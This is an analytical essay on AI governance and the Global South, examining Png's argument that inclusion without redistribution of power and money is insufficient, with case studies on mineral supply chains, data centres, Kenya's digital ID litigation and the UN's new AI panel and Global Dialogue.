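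Participants thought mining had plenty of rules but too little enforcement. One of their examples was Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which makes companies disclose whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. It does not cover cobalt, which is used in batteries. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Participants thought financial pressure was more effective, recalling that the International Monetary Fund had threatened to suspend a $300 million loan to Congo over an undisclosed contract.

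In another example, a World Bank tribunal awarded a mining company $6 billion in 2019 because Pakistan had refused it a permit. Carayannis and colleagues misdate the award to 2022 and say Pakistan refused the permit on environmental grounds, but the environment was not the main issue. One of the provincial government's complaints was that the company would not process enough of the ore locally.

That complaint reflects several participants' view that producer countries gain real leverage only when they refine minerals as well as mine them. A refiner can decide who gets the finished material and on what terms. Nelson made a similar point about China in her opening speech. Nelson (2025), in *RARE/EARTH*, put China's control of cobalt refining at 90%, though the International Energy Agency estimates the share refined in China at closer to four-fifths.

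Recent experience only partly supports the idea. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 and built a large refining industry, which brought investment and exports, but the research group C4ADS estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about three-quarters of the country's refining capacity. Congo gained leverage without refining more, evidently because it mines most of the world's cobalt. The price of cobalt more than doubled after Congo suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas.

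Some participants asked whether these harms have much to do with AI, since land seizures and dangerous mines long predate it and would probably continue if AI development slowed. The copper figures support this doubt. Nelson cited estimates that AI data centres will need an additional million tonnes of copper by 2030. Even if they needed that much every year, it would be less than 4% of the roughly 27 million tonnes of refined copper the world uses annually. Most copper goes into buildings, power grids and machines, so the mines would still exist without AI.

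*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper, offers a partial answer: AI differs from other electronics because it uses a lot of energy and water as well as minerals, and its rapid growth has intensified production. The argument is much stronger for data centres than for mines, because AI companies are directly responsible for a data centre's effects but are only one group of buyers among many at a copper mine. If a data centre takes water from a town, its owner is easy to identify and the town can ask for a different site or cooling system. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that companies often build near poorer communities, where land is cheap and opponents have less political influence, and describes disputes in India and Brazil.

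Two technical claims in the workshop summary are also doubtful. The first is that graphics chips and data centres often need replacing every two to three years. Some chips do fail or become uneconomic that soon, but in 2025 Meta assumed in its accounts that its servers would last five and a half years, and Amazon assumed five years for some of its servers. Data centre buildings last for decades. The second claim is that owners incinerate the chips because recovering the minerals costs too much. Used chips have a resale market, and informal recyclers who burn electronic waste, as they have in Ghana, often do so to recover the copper.

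### Work with the Green Screen Coalition

Png has since moved further towards organising. Data & Society says she holds a strategic role in the Green Screen Coalition and is building alliances in Taiwan, Malaysia, Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica. The coalition is a group of funders and practitioners who want to connect digital rights campaigns with climate justice campaigns. Its members include the Ford Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation, according to the coalition's *Green Screen Catalyst Fund*.

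Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the coalition led a statement from about a hundred organisations on AI's environmental harms. Conde (2025), in *‘Use AI within planetary bounds’*, quotes its warning that AI is locking in the use of fossil fuels and exhausting water, land and raw materials. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, which signed it, says the statement's five groups of demands cover AI's whole supply chain, starting with an end to fossil fuels. Png's 2022 paper mostly described that supply chain, while the statement makes demands of the companies and governments behind it. The statement is the coalition's, though, and can't be read as Png's own position.

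## Why does Png think including the Global South in AI governance is not enough?

International organisations have mostly answered complaints about AI governance by inviting more people from poorer countries to take part in their work. Png names several, including UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the OECD (whose members are mainly rich countries). She doesn't oppose the invitations, but in "At the Tensions of South and North" she argues that they are the first step of a longer reform, and that institutions can take this step without changing much else.

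### The paradox of participation

The invitations came partly because Southern participants had pressed for them, and partly because researchers had begun to measure how well each region was represented. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia underrepresented. Png adds that 58% of such guidelines came from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa. Her figures are now dated, since they come from a January 2021 version of an inventory by the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that 13 African countries had introduced AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

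Png mainly argues that participation can grow without changing who sets agendas, makes decisions and distributes money. She calls this the paradox of participation, a phrase from development studies. Frances Cleaver, who studied development projects, wrote in 1999 that there was little evidence that participation had materially improved the lives of the most vulnerable people.

Suppose a standards committee of 40 people raises its Southern membership from 4 to 16. The organisers can fairly report a fourfold increase, but the final text may hardly change if engineers from three large companies have already written the draft and the committee meets only twice to comment on it. Members who have to pay their own way to Geneva may attend only one of those meetings.

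Whether this counts as failure depends on what inclusion is for. Png follows the philosopher Nancy Fraser in holding that inclusion should redistribute resources and the power to set agendas and make decisions. Anyone who accepts that must agree that new members alone aren't enough. One could instead value inclusion for the information it brings, since a single Kenyan labour lawyer might notice a harm that the rest of the committee had missed. Png would hardly disagree, but she would want to know whether the committee had to act on what the lawyer noticed.

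The paper reviews other people's work and reports no new data. Png doesn't track what new members changed in any AI body, and Cleaver was writing about development projects rather than technical committees. The paper therefore shows that participation can leave power unchanged, but not how often it does.

### Three roles for Southern actors

Png wants governance bodies to give Southern governments, companies, academics and campaigners formal roles, and to design these roles together with them.

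One role is to challenge rules that exclude people. Png's example is Kenya's digital identity scheme, Huduma Namba. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court, arguing that the scheme violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. In January 2020, the High Court barred the collection of DNA and location data and let the rest continue only if the government first introduced adequate regulations.

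The case fits the theory of coloniality better than Png suggests. Kenya's Nubians descend from Sudanese soldiers who served in the British colonial army. After independence, officials treated many of them as foreigners and put them through extra vetting before issuing identity papers. A digital scheme that required those papers would have continued that exclusion. But the case was brought against a Southern government in a national court, so it offers little guidance on challenging an international body.

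Another role is to interpret harms as recognised experts. South Africans, for example, could explain how the Smart ID recalls apartheid. Png argues that the people harmed should define the problem, but that elite institutions, mostly in Western Europe, North America and China, currently have the most say.

*Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025), an interview study of 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics, supports her on privacy. One interviewee, a Nigerian based in Namibia, called the usual concept of privacy a Northern agenda and described caring about the privacy of siblings, mother and neighbours. Some loan apps in Kenya and Nigeria copied borrowers' phone contacts and sent humiliating messages to relatives when a payment was late. The borrowers had agreed to the terms but their relatives hadn't, so a rule based on individual consent would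 miss many of the people harmed.

Png also wants Southern actors to supply other forms of governance, which she sorts by whether people work inside, outside or beyond existing institutions. She recommends co-governance for work inside them, with affected people sharing decisions with officials instead of just commenting. Her examples include participatory budgeting and other programmes in Brazil, Mexico, India and the United States. In the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where participatory budgeting took off in 1989, residents' assemblies ranked projects such as sewers and paving, and the city based its investment budget on their rankings. Png also wants global AI initiatives to pay civil-society groups for taking part in consultations, which they are often asked to do for free.

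Outside the institutions, Southern governments can agree on a common position before they meet the North. Two coalitions already exist for this: the Group of 77, which developing countries formed at the UN in 1964, and the Non-Aligned Movement of states that joined neither side in the Cold War.

Communities also build what they need outside the institutions, without asking permission. Png mentions free software and data that local people collect and own. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has done something similar. It gathered recordings of the Māori language, used them to build speech recognition and kept control of the data. A community can build a speech model this way, but the most advanced general-purpose models are far beyond its means. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training one would cost a billion dollars by 2027.

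### Colonial law and the Fourth Industrial Revolution

Png thinks international law itself limits what inclusion can achieve. Antony Anghie, one of the legal scholars she relies on for its colonial origins, argues that European jurists developed the idea of sovereignty partly by deciding which peoples lacked it. In the nineteenth century, they generally reserved full sovereignty for states they considered civilised. Png therefore favours legal pluralism, in which AI governance would also draw on Hindu, Muslim, African and Chinese law. But the origins of a legal concept don't settle whom it serves now. Former colonies have used the same international law to win independence and defend their borders, and Png herself cites scholars who credit Southern governments with shaping the UN's norms.

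She takes a similar view of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the World Economic Forum's name for the changes AI and related technologies bring. One forecast was that AI would add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030. Png replies that the first industrial revolution relied on labour and raw materials from the colonies, and that countries and companies with an early lead tend to keep it. This doesn't refute the forecast, but the total could be distributed in almost any way, and most poor countries could gain very little.

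### The UN's AI panel as a test

The UN's new AI bodies are a good test of Png's argument, because the UN designed them with poorer countries in mind. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It also created an annual Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss the findings.

The Global South is far better represented on the panel than in the old inventory of guidelines. Going by the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, 21 of the 40 members come from countries that the UN's trade body would place in the Global South, including two from China. Eight members (20%) are African, which is about Africa's share of the world's population. However, four of the eight are professors at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth leads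 a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. They can still have strong ties to home (one of the four co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso), but counting nationalities overstates how many members work in Southern institutions.

The members came from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General chose the 40 members and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

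Poorer countries also gained some control of the agenda. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives each body two co-chairs, one of them from a developing country, and lets the Dialogue's co-chairs choose its main topics. In 2026, the Dialogue's co-chairs were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who invited governments and others to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. But the panel assesses existing research, so if few people have studied data workers in Ghana, it has little to assess on that subject, however many of its members are African.

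Southern governments had wanted more influence over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc asked for a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel, and for a bigger role in nominating its experts. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They had a good reason, since governments can distort scientific findings. But governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, and Oweke cites it as evidence that political legitimacy and scientific credibility can coexist.

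Neither body had much to decide, because the panel can't set rules and the Dialogue can't enforce any. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The need to bridge AI divides was a recurring theme, but none of this binds a company or a government. An American official quoted in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

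The General Assembly also provided no new money. It told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, including for the travel of people from developing countries. Someone from a poor country may therefore need a donor to attend. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Funders can influence people without making explicit demands. A South African academic told Radiya-Dixit and Christin that researchers with large grants from technology companies naturally want to "keep them happy".

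By Png's standard, the UN redistributed seats thoroughly, but only some control over the agenda and hardly any money. Poorer countries get nearly equal standing in bodies that decide almost nothing, an outcome Png doesn't discuss. That standing may still be worth having, because governments relied on the climate panel's reports when they negotiated the climate treaties, even though the panel can't make rules either.

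The exercise also exposes a weakness in the standard. Png doesn't say how much power has to shift before inclusion counts as reform, so a determined critic could conclude that almost any institution falls short. It would be fairer to ask whether anyone can name a decision that went differently because Southern members were there.

### What Southern governments are asking for

Outside the UN, representation is less consistent. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. Okolo and Raji report that no country in what they call the Global Majority, including these five, was among its 16 signatories by July 2025. This resembles Png's paradox, but governments are free to decline a treaty they helped write. The summit talks that France led in the summer of 2026 are a better example. France involved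 India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, but the commitments on child safety called for a common framework among advanced economies.

Southern governments have also held summits and written rules of their own. In April 2025, Rwanda hosted an AI summit that produced a declaration supported by 49 of the African Union's 55 members, and in February 2026 India hosted the global AI summit. The African Union's 2024 strategy supports Png's claim that Southern institutions would define harm differently. It covers electronic waste, data centres' use of water, and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity, as well as bias and data protection.

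Other Southern rules are much closer to Northern ones. Okolo and Raji find that the guide from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has principles similar to the OECD's, and that AI bills in Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. Png could attribute this similarity to the European market, which rewards companies for following European rules. But some lawmakers may think the European approach is sensible.

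Many Southern governments seem to want faster access to AI at least as much as they want new institutions. In *AI and the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, Danish (2026) emphasizes digital skills, infrastructure and flexible national rules. Danish notes that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income ones, and also wants the South to lead in international negotiations. The South Centre, a policy research organization set up by developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement to the Geneva meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the Group of 77 and China called for the "fair inclusion" of developing countries, which Png considers only a beginning.

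These demands overlap with hers, because financing redistributes resources. They differ from hers where cheap labour or weak regulation attracts investors. In December 2024, *Time* reported that Kenya's president, William Ruto, supported a law to stop workers from suing the foreign clients of outsourcing companies. Former content moderators were suing Meta at the time.

### Who speaks for the South?

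A governance body that wanted Kenya's view on data work would therefore hear different views from the president and the moderators. Png recognises that governments and citizens often want different things, and says their disagreements need strategic attention. She would give both a role, but has no rule for which should prevail. Deferring to either side is a problem, because many governments don't represent the people AI harms and campaigners aren't elected.

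Radiya-Dixit and Christin open their study with a question from a 2023 event about who will represent the Global South "at the AI policy table". Some of their interviewees shared Png's reservations about the term "Global South". A Black Brazilian said that Black Brazilians often had more in common with India's lower castes than with white elites in São Paulo, and a South African researcher objected to China's claim to belong to the Global South.

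An Ethiopian researcher in Europe described a panel facilitator who kept asking about AI regulation in Africa, as if its more than 50 countries had a single policy. The researcher wanted to be recognized as an expert in a field rather than as a representative of a region. This complicates Png's second role, because a body that reserves seats for people who can interpret Southern harms may ask a specialist in machine translation to speak for a continent.

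All 20 interviewees spoke English, 15 had doctorates and few worked in government, so the study shows what some professionals think, not what most people in these countries want. Its recommendation to name the region or community concerned is still practical. A body drafting rules on data labelling could then invite labellers from Nairobi, whose knowledge is relevant, instead of looking for someone to represent the South.

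### Local harms and common rules

Even if each community defines harm for itself, companies and regulators still need some common rules. Png proposes making standards "comparable rather than universal", an idea she takes from other scholars. Countries would keep their own definitions, and someone would check that the protections were broadly equivalent.

She doesn't say who would do the checking, and that matters. The European Commission already does something similar for privacy. Other countries write their own laws, but the Commission decides whether those laws protect data well enough for European data to flow there freely. By the end of 2025, it had approved Argentina and Uruguay but no African country.

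Governments can also use local definitions against their citizens, for instance by classing criticism of the president as a threat to national values. Some minimum of shared rights seems necessary to prevent this, but Png's preference for pluralism gives us no way to choose it. Human rights treaties could supply that minimum. In her own Kenyan case, the campaigners relied on rights to privacy and equality that appear in such treaties as well as in Kenya's constitution, so universal standards helped the people she wants to protect.

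### Bargaining power

Png says little about why powerful governments and companies would agree to any of this. She relies mainly on coalitions, which bring votes, but votes alone can achieve little. The United States lost the 117 to 2 vote and gave up nothing. Similarly, in 1974 developing countries won General Assembly approval for the New International Economic Order, a programme for fairer trade and more control over foreign companies, but rich countries never carried out most of it.

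Poorer countries did better at the World Trade Organization in 2001, when they won a declaration that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Rich countries wanted a new round of trade talks, and they needed the poorer countries to agree because the organisation works by consensus. This suggests that Southern governments gain most where they can withhold something the powerful want.

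A few countries may be able to bargain with minerals, and more can bargain with access to their customers. An employee of a large technology company told Radiya-Dixit and Christin that its future users would be in the Global South and called this "a huge opportunity". India or Brazil could demand better pay for data workers or local control of data in return for access to their markets. A small country probably couldn't unless it negotiated jointly with its neighbours, which are often competing with it for the same data centre.
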